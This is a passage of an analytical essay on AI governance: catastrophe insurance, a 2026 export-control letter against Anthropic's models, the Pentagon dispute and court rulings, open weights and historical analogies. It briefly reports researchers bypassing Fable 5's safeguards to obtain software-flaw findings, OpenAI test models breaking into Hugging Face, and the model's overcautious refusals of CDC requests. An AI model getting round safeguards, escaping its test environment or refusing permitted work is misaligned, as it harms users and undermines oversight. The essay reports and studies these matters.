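Insurers do not always make their customers safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied cyber insurance and concluded that insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on security. CSIS summarises the argument that insurers may even have financed more attacks by routinely paying ransoms. Trout expects better results for catastrophic risks because insurers would have to pool their money, as they do for nuclear power, and a pool has no rivals to undercut it. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect the plants. Trout has since joined a company that sells AI insurance, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

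Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who study insurance law, think worries about whether AI risks can be insured will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and the two scholars expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyber risks. However, the cyber market took about twenty years to develop, and a similar market for AI would not by itself make a developer insure against harm greater than its own assets.

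### A backstop on the nuclear pattern

No private insurer could cover the worst cases, and Weil accepts that premiums would not reflect them. An insurer has no reason to charge for losses beyond the amount that would bankrupt it.

The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, each operator buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator in the country pays a share, and the government backs both layers. According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues outline a version for AI with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

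Sharing the cost gives each company a reason to watch its rivals. Trout writes that American nuclear operators inspect one another through an industry institute, which once helped to force out a utility's chief executive by taking warnings the utility had ignored to its board and regulator. A $20 billion pool split among a hundred reactors comes to about $200 million each, but split among six AI developers it would come to over $3 billion each.

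Trout would also copy the nuclear rule that one party bears all the liability. For events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, the developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault, up to a limit. This would avoid years of argument over who in the chain was to blame, and insurers would not have to cover the same event more than once. The rule would work badly in the missing-allergy case, because the software firm had the cheapest precaution and would no longer have to pay for neglecting it. The case for the rule is stronger when an autonomous system causes a disaster that no deployer could have stopped.

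CSIS warns that the nuclear comparison is loose. The government knows where every reactor is, and an accident happens at one of them, whereas a fault in a model could appear in thousands of businesses that share no regulator. This is a strong objection to nuclear-style coverage of deployers' losses, but a weaker one to such coverage for developers, because only a few companies train the most capable models. The objection is stronger for developers of open-weight models, who may be abroad, may earn little, and cannot withdraw the copies.

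Congress would also have to define which events qualify. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in losses, and they did not settle until January 2024.

A backstop can make developers and insurers less careful, because someone else pays for the worst outcomes. CSIS says that if the optimists are right, its version would never pay out and so would cost nothing, but companies might still take more risks from the day it existed. Making the industry pay first reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

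The government might end up paying even without a backstop. After the September 2001 attacks, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which stopped construction projects and grounded aircraft, and Congress stepped in the next year. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion if insurers withdrew as suddenly as they did then. If Congress would rescue the market anyway, setting up a scheme beforehand would at least let it collect money from developers first.

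## Who decides how a general-purpose model may be used?

A developer that may have to pay for harm has a reason to restrict how people use its model. Governments also want a say, to keep the model away from enemies and to use it themselves in ways its developer forbids. Customers would rather use what they pay for without asking permission. People who download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can largely use it that way. Two disputes in 2026 between Anthropic and the US government tested these competing claims.

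### What a developer can forbid

Anthropic restricts the use of its Claude models in three ways, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It trains the models to follow human values and intentions. The commercial version has safeguards that detect and sometimes block activity Anthropic considers harmful. Customers also agree to a usage policy that rules out applications Claude was not developed for or is not ready to handle.

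Anthropic has much less control over Claude Gov, the version for American national security agencies. Monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot directly see how the Defense Department uses the model, so it can rely only on the department's contractual promise to follow the usage policy.

Safeguards that block requests sometimes stop people with good reasons for asking. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners adjusted it.

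Such errors are hard to avoid because attackers are rare. The Indian Express reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and a weaker model then answered instead. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are attacks, and the safeguards catch them all while being triggered in 4 per cent of sessions. Of the 40,000 sessions interrupted, 39,900 would not be attacks. Anthropic says it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. That may be a sensible trade-off, but its customers had no part in the decision.

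### Three weeks in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5, and a small group of trusted organisations got Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from both models. The ban covered everyone who was not a US citizen or permanent resident, including those in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, called this the first export control to target specific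 AI models.

The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, which led the model to identify flaws in software. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassey, passed the finding to officials. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

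The two sides disagreed about how serious the weakness was and what had happened before the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the technique could make a cyberweapon work and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. By his account, described in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic refused and the export control was a last resort. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow weakness. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases.

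Anthropic later tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, on the most worrying example from Amazon's report. It says all eight produced the same result as Fable 5. If so, the order kept almost nothing from an attacker willing to switch models. But Anthropic was testing a claim against its own product, and the government published no technical evidence to compare with the result.

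On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power to test them. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

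The order got the weakness fixed. A request might also have been enough, depending on whose account of the days before the letter is right.

The order also made government vetting look less voluntary. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* notes that the letter arrived ten days after President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

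### Is an answer from a chatbot an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, without public notice or comment, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had sent such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Applying one to a chatbot raises the question of what, if anything, is exported when someone abroad uses it.

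A model's weights are its parameters, and sending them abroad would clearly be an export. But Fable 5's weights stayed on servers, so a control on them would have affected only the foreign Anthropic employees who worked with them. Rozenshtein notes that those employees might include the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Another theory is that some of a model's answers count as exports. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. This seems to be the government's best argument, because an answer does reach the user. However, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

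That left the government relying on the idea that letting a foreigner use a model exports it. American law does treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But in 2016 the Commerce Department explained that a release has to reveal the technology, and that the possibility of access is not enough. A Fable 5 user sees neither the weights nor the source code. The department could answer that foreign laboratories send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the replies, a practice called distillation. A good reply, from the essay in Harvard Law Review, is that engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not count showing a foreigner the finished program as an export of this kind.

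The department also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but its order restricted nationals of every country. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, so a court may never settle the legal question.

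Rozenshtein thinks the order had at least a plausible legal basis, but that Congress should set proper standards if officials are going to switch models on and off. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that without broader safety rules, private letters may be the only tool the department has. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in statute. The FRONTIER Act's suspension power, which depends on a stated level of risk and lasts for a fixed time, is closer to such a process than the June letter was.

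### The Pentagon asks for all lawful uses

In the earlier dispute, by contrast, the government wanted fewer restrictions than the developer. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to put Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

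Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the reasons in emails to the department. Anthropic's testing suggested that Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. Anthropic also thought AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. If that is right, a promise to stay within the law gives less protection than it appears to.

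The department thought that a supplier should not decide such matters. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives in February 2026 that other suppliers had never raised these concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. The strongest version of this argument comes from the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, its lawyer Joel Thayer says a company may decline the government's business but cannot embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's board as they can a president.

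Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a supply-chain risk or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. At 3.47 that afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside military work. In March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different statutes.

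The lawsuits were about how far the government could go in punishing a company that refused its terms. Nobody disputed that the department could choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal court in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

The Californian case concerned a statute that defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The government had by then conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and nobody disputed that the company had no back door into Claude once the department was running it. The government's remaining argument was that officials could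 not trust a company that criticised them in the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a prior hearing. She noted that the department kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic after the ban, which she took as evidence that nobody really feared sabotage. She later issued a permanent injunction, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026).

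The statute in the Washington case, passed in 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the appeals court ruled two to one for the government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains the majority's view that training Claude to refuse some tasks manipulates the product, whatever the company's motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared a critical defence system might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He also cited tasks that Claude had already refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop sabotage and that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's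 demands or risk being labelled a threat.

The courts can both be right about their statutes, since the appeals court accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but their views on free speech conflict. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism, while the appeals court thought it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The department had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years, which is some evidence for the appeals court's view. But a ban on companies' unrelated business with Anthropic is some evidence for Lin's, because it goes well beyond what a disappointed customer needs.

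The appeals court's reading of "manipulate" is worryingly wide. Developers routinely train models to refuse some requests, so it could cover almost any of them. The National Law Review adds that it might also cover ordinary software firms, if they can push updates or cut off customers who do not pay. The Secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But those conditions may not limit the power much, because the court readily accepted a "clean break" instead of a review of each system that used Claude.

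The Washington designation remains in force despite the Californian ruling. Contractors may not use Claude in performing a covered defence contract, and it is unclear whether that includes, for example, a personnel system that indirectly supports the work. Some may drop Claude altogether to be safe. Anthropic and the government have both reduced the choices of contractors who had no part in their dispute.

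Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it. The prediction rests on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive.

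### What open weights change

The Commerce Department could remove Fable 5 worldwide with one letter because one company held the only copies. Many users depend on a few such companies. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders. By an estimate that worries insurers, three developers account for more than 80 per cent of deployments. Concentration makes a technology easier for the state to control, as it did with supercomputers, but it also exposes customers to the decisions of a few executives and officials.

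Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, a government has no company it can order to cut off access. Reddie notes that such models have so far been left out of export licensing because nobody can practically contain them after publication. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5's result in Anthropic's tests, comes from a Chinese company that has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. An American order to Anthropic does not restrict the use of those published models.

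In practice, a developer can do little to enforce its usage policy on someone who runs a downloaded model. It can write restrictions into the licence and sue over a breach, but it cannot see the breach happen or switch the model off. A defence ministry or a criminal could use such a model for surveillance without negotiating with the developer. A hospital could also run its note-taking tool on one, knowing that no foreign government or supplier could suddenly withdraw it.

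Running a large model still takes expensive equipment, which limits this freedom. DeepSeek's V3, for example, needs 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, more than eight data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each can hold. Most people would therefore rent such a model from a hosting company, which can refuse customers and must obey the law where it operates. But a determined group with a few hundred thousand dollars can buy its own chips and run the model without a host.

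Developers cannot take back model weights once they have published them, so releasing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than keeping a safe one private for too long. A developer that withholds a safe model can publish it after a year's delay, whereas one that releases a dangerous model can only hope that defences improve before someone misuses it. This is a good reason to test a model thoroughly before releasing its weights, but a much weaker reason to keep them private when less capable public models can already do the same things.

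### A duty to serve

When a few companies control something everyone needs, one old answer is to make them public utilities. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) proposes this for AI, arguing that the underlying models share features with electricity infrastructure. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argues more narrowly that people shut out of these models may be at a great economic disadvantage, and points to American utility law, which bars unreasonable differences in price and service between similar customers.

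Under a full duty to serve, a developer could not turn away a lawful customer, cut one off over a disagreement or reserve its best model for favoured partners. An electricity company has no right to ask what a factory makes. When the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its models, it was in effect demanding a duty to serve, and a utility law would probably have required Anthropic to agree.

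A duty to serve would also make it harder for developers to refuse dangerous requests. Jacobin's argument starts from OpenAI's warning in 2025 that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, but refusing requests is one of the main defences against that danger. Asking for flaws in a piece of software, for example, is lawful, and most people who ask want to fix them, so a developer that had to meet every lawful request would find it very hard to keep Fable 5's safeguards.

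A workable version would need exceptions. Power companies can refuse to connect a building with dangerous wiring, and an AI law could similarly let developers refuse kinds of request that a regulator had listed as dangerous. The developer would have to publish its rules, apply them to all customers alike and let people appeal. Such a law would have settled the Pentagon dispute in public and in advance, because the regulator or Congress would have had to decide whether autonomous weapons belonged on the list. But a regulator that had to approve each change might take far longer than Anthropic, which changed its filter within about two weeks of the June letter.

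### Is there a natural monopoly?

The case for regulating electricity companies as utilities rested on natural monopoly. Developing a model costs a great deal however many people use it, while answering each request costs comparatively little, which sounds similar to electricity. The average cost is:

average cost = development cost ÷ units sold + cost of serving one unit

Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and $2 per unit of text to serve, and customers buy 3 billion units. One developer could supply them at a cost of $3 a unit. If three developers each built a model and took a third of the market, the cost would be $5 a unit, so competition would be very wasteful. If the market grew tenfold, the cost would be $2.10 with one developer and $2.30 with three. One developer would still be about 9 per cent cheaper, but a monopolist could easily raise its price by more than that.

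Developers may spend more on each new model as the market grows, which would keep the saving from having a single supplier large. So far, that spending has not produced a single supplier. Hegseth said he had many other vendors to choose from, and Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5 was that its rivals' models could do the same thing. Both had an interest in the matter, but either statement would be surprising in a natural monopoly. AI developers also do not need to run their own wires to each house, as competing electricity companies would, so a customer can often switch by changing some software.

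*Beyond Social Media Analogues* (2024) notes that governments usually impose such duties only where incumbents have significant market power and some barrier makes a market solution unlikely. The duties also raise compliance costs and can entrench the firms they apply to. Price regulation would fit especially badly because a utility commission spreads the cost of a power station over decades, whereas AI developers replace their models several times a year.

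A ban on unfair discrimination would suit a market of a few competing developers better. In *AI Neutrality* (2026), Ramzanali and Wheeler propose a neutrality requirement for developers that sell other firms access to their models, because many of these developers also sell their own applications. A developer that makes a coding assistant, for example, has a reason to give rival assistants slower or more expensive service. The requirement would bar unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality that hinders competitors. Developers could still refuse dangerous requests, as long as they applied the same rules to their rivals' products and their own.

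Even this rule would be hard to apply to safety decisions. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, the scheme that gave selected organisations access to Mythos 5. Limiting a model that can attack software to organisations that protect a lot of it is a reasonable precaution, but it also gives some of the largest technology companies a tool that smaller security firms cannot buy. In June, the Commerce Department similarly restored access to a list of approved organisations before everyone else. A regulator could not tell whether such a list was a precaution or a favour without knowing why each organisation was on it.

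## How far do the comparisons with electricity and computing hold for AI?

The duty to serve, the testing label and the numerical threshold all come from the history of electricity and computing. People who propose them for AI assume that AI resembles those technologies closely enough for them to work. Opponents of new rules cite the same history, usually to argue that earlier governments waited to regulate.

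### When the rules came

Edison's Pearl Street station, the first commercial central power station in the United States, opened in September 1882 with 59 customers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. The census did not ask about home lighting until 1940, when 78.7 per cent of homes had electric light, so figures for earlier years are estimates.

The share of U.S. households with a computer rose from 8.2 per cent in 1984 to 51 per cent in 2000, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Households With a Computer and Internet Use* (2010), and was 89 per cent in 2016, according to the Bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States*. For AI, the nearest long-running measure is the share of adults who use chatbots, which was 33 per cent in 2024 and 49 per cent in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The 2023 figure,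 from Pew's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026), covers ChatGPT alone.

| Milestone | Electricity | Computing | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial use | 1882, Edison's New York station (59 customers) | 1951, first computers on sale (no homes) | 2022, ChatGPT (18% of adults by 2023) |
| First safety code | 1881, New York insurers' wiring rules (almost no homes) | 2024, EU Cyber Resilience Act (about 90% of homes) | 2024, Chinese test standard for generative AI (33% of adults) |
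| First economic regulator with full powers | 1907, New York and Wisconsin commissions (8% of homes) | None | None |
| First product liability law to name it | 1985, European directive (nearly all homes) | 2026, new EU directive (about 90% of homes) | 2026, the same directive (49% of adults) |

Several of these rules come from other countries because the United States has no equivalent, but all the shares are for the United States. The last row uses product liability because it is the only kind of general accountability law that now covers all three technologies. The 1985 directive listed electricity as a product, and its replacement adds software.

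Lawmakers regulated AI within a few years, but by then many people were already using it. The first safety standard came about two years after ChatGPT and the liability law four years after it, whereas computing had neither for more than seventy years. But a third of American adults already used chatbots when China issued its standard, while only about one home in twelve had electricity when New York and Wisconsin set up their commissions. Lawmakers who wanted to act before a tenth of the public used the technology would have had over 25 years with electricity and probably less than one with AI.

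The start dates are debatable. If electricity starts with the arc lights on Broadway in 1880, the insurers' rules came a year after first use instead of a year before. Economists who compare speeds of adoption usually date computing from the IBM PC of 1981, which cuts the wait for the Cyber Resilience Act from 73 years to 43. AI could be dated from 2020, when OpenAI began selling programmers access to its models, or earlier if purpose-built AI counts.

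The end dates matter just as much. Massachusetts had a weak electricity commission in 1887, and counting it would shorten the wait for an economic regulator from 25 years to five. The Cyber Resilience Act became law in 2024, but most of its duties start in December 2027. If only general federal statutes counted, the AI column would be blank below its first row.

Wiring rules came early, while software security rules came late by almost any choice of dates. Whether AI rules are early or late depends on whether the number of years or the number of users matters more. The number of users seems the better guide for monopoly rules, because monopoly does its harm once people depend on a service, but neither measure is ideal for safety rules.

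### Why factories were slow to electrify

In the late 1980s, economists were puzzled that productivity had barely improved even though companies had bought so many computers. The economic historian Paul David pointed to an earlier case, the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current. He wrote that people in 1900 might well have said dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics" (David 1989).

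In 1900, electric motors provided only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half, according to David (1990). He pointed out that by 1900, as much time had passed since Edison's lamp of 1879 as had passed between the first memory chips and his own article.

David and Wright (1999) explain the delay in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to each machine. The building had to be strong enough to hold the shafts, and workers placed machines where the shafts could reach them. At first, owners who bought electric motors used them to turn sections of the old shafting, an arrangement called group drive. This saved some fuel but left the factory as it was.

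The larger gains came from unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor. Builders could then put up light, single-storey factories, and managers could arrange machines to follow the flow of materials. They could also change one department without stopping the rest.

Factory owners had good reason to wait before switching to electricity. Suppose an old factory costs $100,000 a year to run, while a new electric one would cost $80,000 a year to run plus $30,000 a year to finance, and all the running costs are wages. The owner would lose $10,000 a year by switching. If wages rise by 60 per cent, the old factory costs $160,000 a year and the new one $128,000 plus the same $30,000, so switching saves $2,000 a year.

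Something like this happened. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, largely because mass immigration from Europe had ended. Power from the regional companies had also become cheaper. Electric motors supplied just over half of factory power in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Manufacturing output per unit of capital and labour, which had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, grew by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1920s.

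David and Wright give regulation some of the credit, because power companies that escaped city government control found it easier to raise money and build regional networks. But Lyon and Wilson's estimates suggest that companies built less in states with a commission.

### Is AI spreading faster?

People have been quicker to try generative AI than they were to try the internet or the PC. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* finds that generative AI reached nearly 40 per cent of people about two years after its first mass-market product. Counted the same way, the internet took about five years to reach that share and the PC about twelve.

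AI has spread this quickly partly because it builds on the earlier technologies. Electricity companies had to run wires down the street, and electricians had to put more in the walls. A PC cost a household thousands of dollars. ChatGPT had a free version that people could use with devices and internet connections they already had.

Survey estimates of how many people use AI also differ. In June 2025, 57 per cent of adults told the Census Bureau that someone in their household had recently used it, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026). SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) found that 65 per cent of adults had used an AI platform in the past week, three months after Pew found that only 49 per cent used chatbots at all. Asking about households gives a higher figure than asking about individuals, because one person's use counts for the whole household, but it is the closest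 match to the old figures for electricity and computers.

Frequent use of AI seems to be growing quickly. Edelman (2026), in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*, reports that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 per cent in March to 19 per cent in August. But Pew found that 24 per cent were already using chatbots daily in February, so the growth within one survey is more informative than the level in any single survey.

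Work is a better test of David's argument, though the result depends on what a survey counts. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18 per cent of firms had adopted AI, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78 per cent of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted some kind of AI. These can all be true, because most firms are tiny and most people work for large ones. Only 12 per cent of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week.

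Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they performed, and which of those they did with AI's help. In four out of five occupations, more than 20 per cent of workers used AI. But AI use never exceeded 70 per cent of the people doing a given task, and for most tasks it was below half. They call this pattern "widespread but shallow".

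Many offices therefore seem to be at something like the group-drive stage, with a chatbot attached to work that managers have not redesigned. The journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* estimated from its 2024 surveys that AI was helping with 1 to 7 per cent of all working hours and saved users time equal to 1.4 per cent of total hours. Those figures are old for such a fast-moving field. Bick and colleagues expect use to deepen, because workers who have learned to use AI for one task tend to try it on others.

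They also found that clerical workers use AI less than one would expect from forecasts of its abilities, and suggest privacy and compliance rules as one reason. Liability may similarly limit its use in care and safety work. If so, accountability rules help determine how fast AI spreads, which makes it hard to treat the speed of adoption as something lawmakers only respond to.

### AI as a normal technology

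In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor called AI a normal technology, like electricity or the internet. They argue that it may well transform the economy, but over decades, and that people can stay in control of it. They distinguish between improving AI's methods, building products with them, and getting organisations to adopt the products. Methods can improve very fast, but organisations change their habits slowly, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They cite the dynamo as one precedent for this slow change. They also distrust the comparison with the PC, since trying a free chatbot takes far less commitment than buying a computer.

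They conclude that if the changes are gradual, governments have time to learn from mistakes and should strengthen defences across society before restricting who may have a powerful model.

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, agrees that general-purpose technologies usually change societies gradually and unevenly. But he thinks AI could be an exception if it eventually replaces human labour in most fields, in which case the closest precedents would be the Industrial Revolution and the invention of farming. With the dynamo, factories changed only as fast as engineers and managers could redesign them. AI would remove part of that delay, because an AI agent can do some of the redesigning or work through the software an office already has.

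*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes tests for which view is right. Under these tests, AI would be a break with history if AI systems improved their own training without human oversight, if harm grew faster than the means of checking it, or if schools, labour markets and law had only months to adapt instead of years. By the last test, law is still coping, though with difficulty. The EU proposed its rules for high-risk uses in April 2021, and they will apply in December 2027. Between those dates, chatbots appeared and reached about half of American adults.

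Slow adoption protects the public from careless use of AI in hospitals and courts, because those institutions take years to change. It does not protect against someone using a model to attack those institutions, or against an accident at an AI laboratory. OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face although no customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use AI too, which is true of companies with good security staff but less true of a small hospital.

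Their view fits what surveys have found about work so far, but the comparison with the dynamo would look badly wrong if AI adoption passed 70 per cent for most office tasks within two or three years.

### Wait for harm, or settle the rules early?

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in 1980. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

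In the history of electricity, engineers at Underwriters Laboratories judged asbestos fireproof long before doctors established how its dust harmed people's lungs. In 1884, when the streets were already full of wires, New York's legislature ordered companies to bury them, but the wires were still killing people five years later.

One response is to wait before regulating. In *AI governance*, the consultant Williamson (2023) argues that there was never a "law of steam, electricity or connected computing", and that people could innovate without permission. In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, he says that regulators waited until the dangers of particular applications were visible before addressing them, as they did with rail safety.

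This is only partly right as history. Britain passed the Electric Lighting Act, which allowed binding safety rules, in 1882, the year Edison's station opened in New York. The American insurers' wiring code also applied regardless of what a building's owner used the power for. Americans did wait with steam boilers, and their national code came 49 years after the Sultana explosion.

Williamson's argument for neutral rules is better. If a law applies only to AI, a firm may keep using a less accurate human process because it involves less paperwork. He also thinks that if AI makes mass surveillance cheap, the remedy is a law on surveillance, whether people or AI carry it out. Anthropic's complaint to the Pentagon, that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, supports him here.

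The same history can also support the opposite conclusion, that the first experts and standards shape what comes later. Edison's company trained many of the early electricians, and other firms copied its manuals. Britain's current wiring regulations and the customary boundary between supplier and customer both have roots in rules from 1881 and 1882.

But early experts can also be wrong or self-interested. Edison wanted a ban on his competitors' current, and the early American wiring codes contradicted one another. The practice of insurers, engineers and city officials revising a common code proved more lasting than anything in the first code.

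That suggests settling early who may revise the rules for AI and how, while keeping the numbers in them easy to change. Collingridge similarly advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be mistaken. By that principle, it is good that the European Commission can change its compute threshold without a new law, and publishing the weights of a powerful model is the riskiest kind of decision because it can't be undone.

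### A product that keeps changing

Comparing AI with another technology can help even where the two differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and finds that several uses of the comparison do not depend on the two being alike. For example, a comparison can show why a policy that worked elsewhere would fail for AI.

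Underwriters Laboratories could rely on its test of a sample switch as long as the factory kept making the same switch. Power companies held the voltage steady while they replaced their generators, so nobody had to retest lamps when a company bought a new turbine.

When a developer updates a model, the customer's product changes too. In the earlier hospital example, checking 1,000 summaries after every monthly update would take a doctor about 1,000 hours a year. Ordinary software is a closer comparison because its makers have sent out updates for decades. But a programmer who fixes a bug usually knows which part of the program has changed, while retraining a model can alter its answers on subjects the developer was not thinking about.

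A developer could narrow the gap by letting customers keep one version for a year. Customers would then have a stable version to test, but they would get safety improvements later.

### Software that acts

Electric current follows the wires, and a fuse cuts it off when it gets too high, whatever the cause. Engineers can build partial equivalents for AI agents, such as a $100 spending limit that prevents an agent from losing $10,000. But an agent that can send messages or run code can do serious damage without exceeding any numerical limit an engineer could have set.

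Computing has a closer precedent in the Morris worm, which spread without further instructions from its author. But its method was fixed, so engineers who took a copy apart could work out how to stop it. An AI agent can take different steps towards the same goal each time, so blocking one route does not block the others. The comparison with electricity is weakest on this point. The remedies that carry over are those that restrict what an agent can reach, such as a properly sealed test environment.

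### A hazard without a unit

Electrical engineers could set numerical safety limits because voltage and current directly measure the danger. The number of operations used to train a model has no such direct link to harm, as the comparison of DeepSeek's V3 with Llama 3.1 showed.

Some of AI's hazards can still be measured, such as how often an image tool digitally undresses a person on request. The wiring code also covered only some hazards, fire and shock, and left the rest to other laws. Lawmakers could do the same for AI, with direct rules for a short list of countable outputs and ordinary law for the rest.

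The division is less clear for AI. An electric shock is separate from whatever the customer wanted the electricity for. When a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the harm comes from the advice the user asked for, so one answer can raise questions under both the law on AI models and the law on medicine.

### Faults that everyone shares

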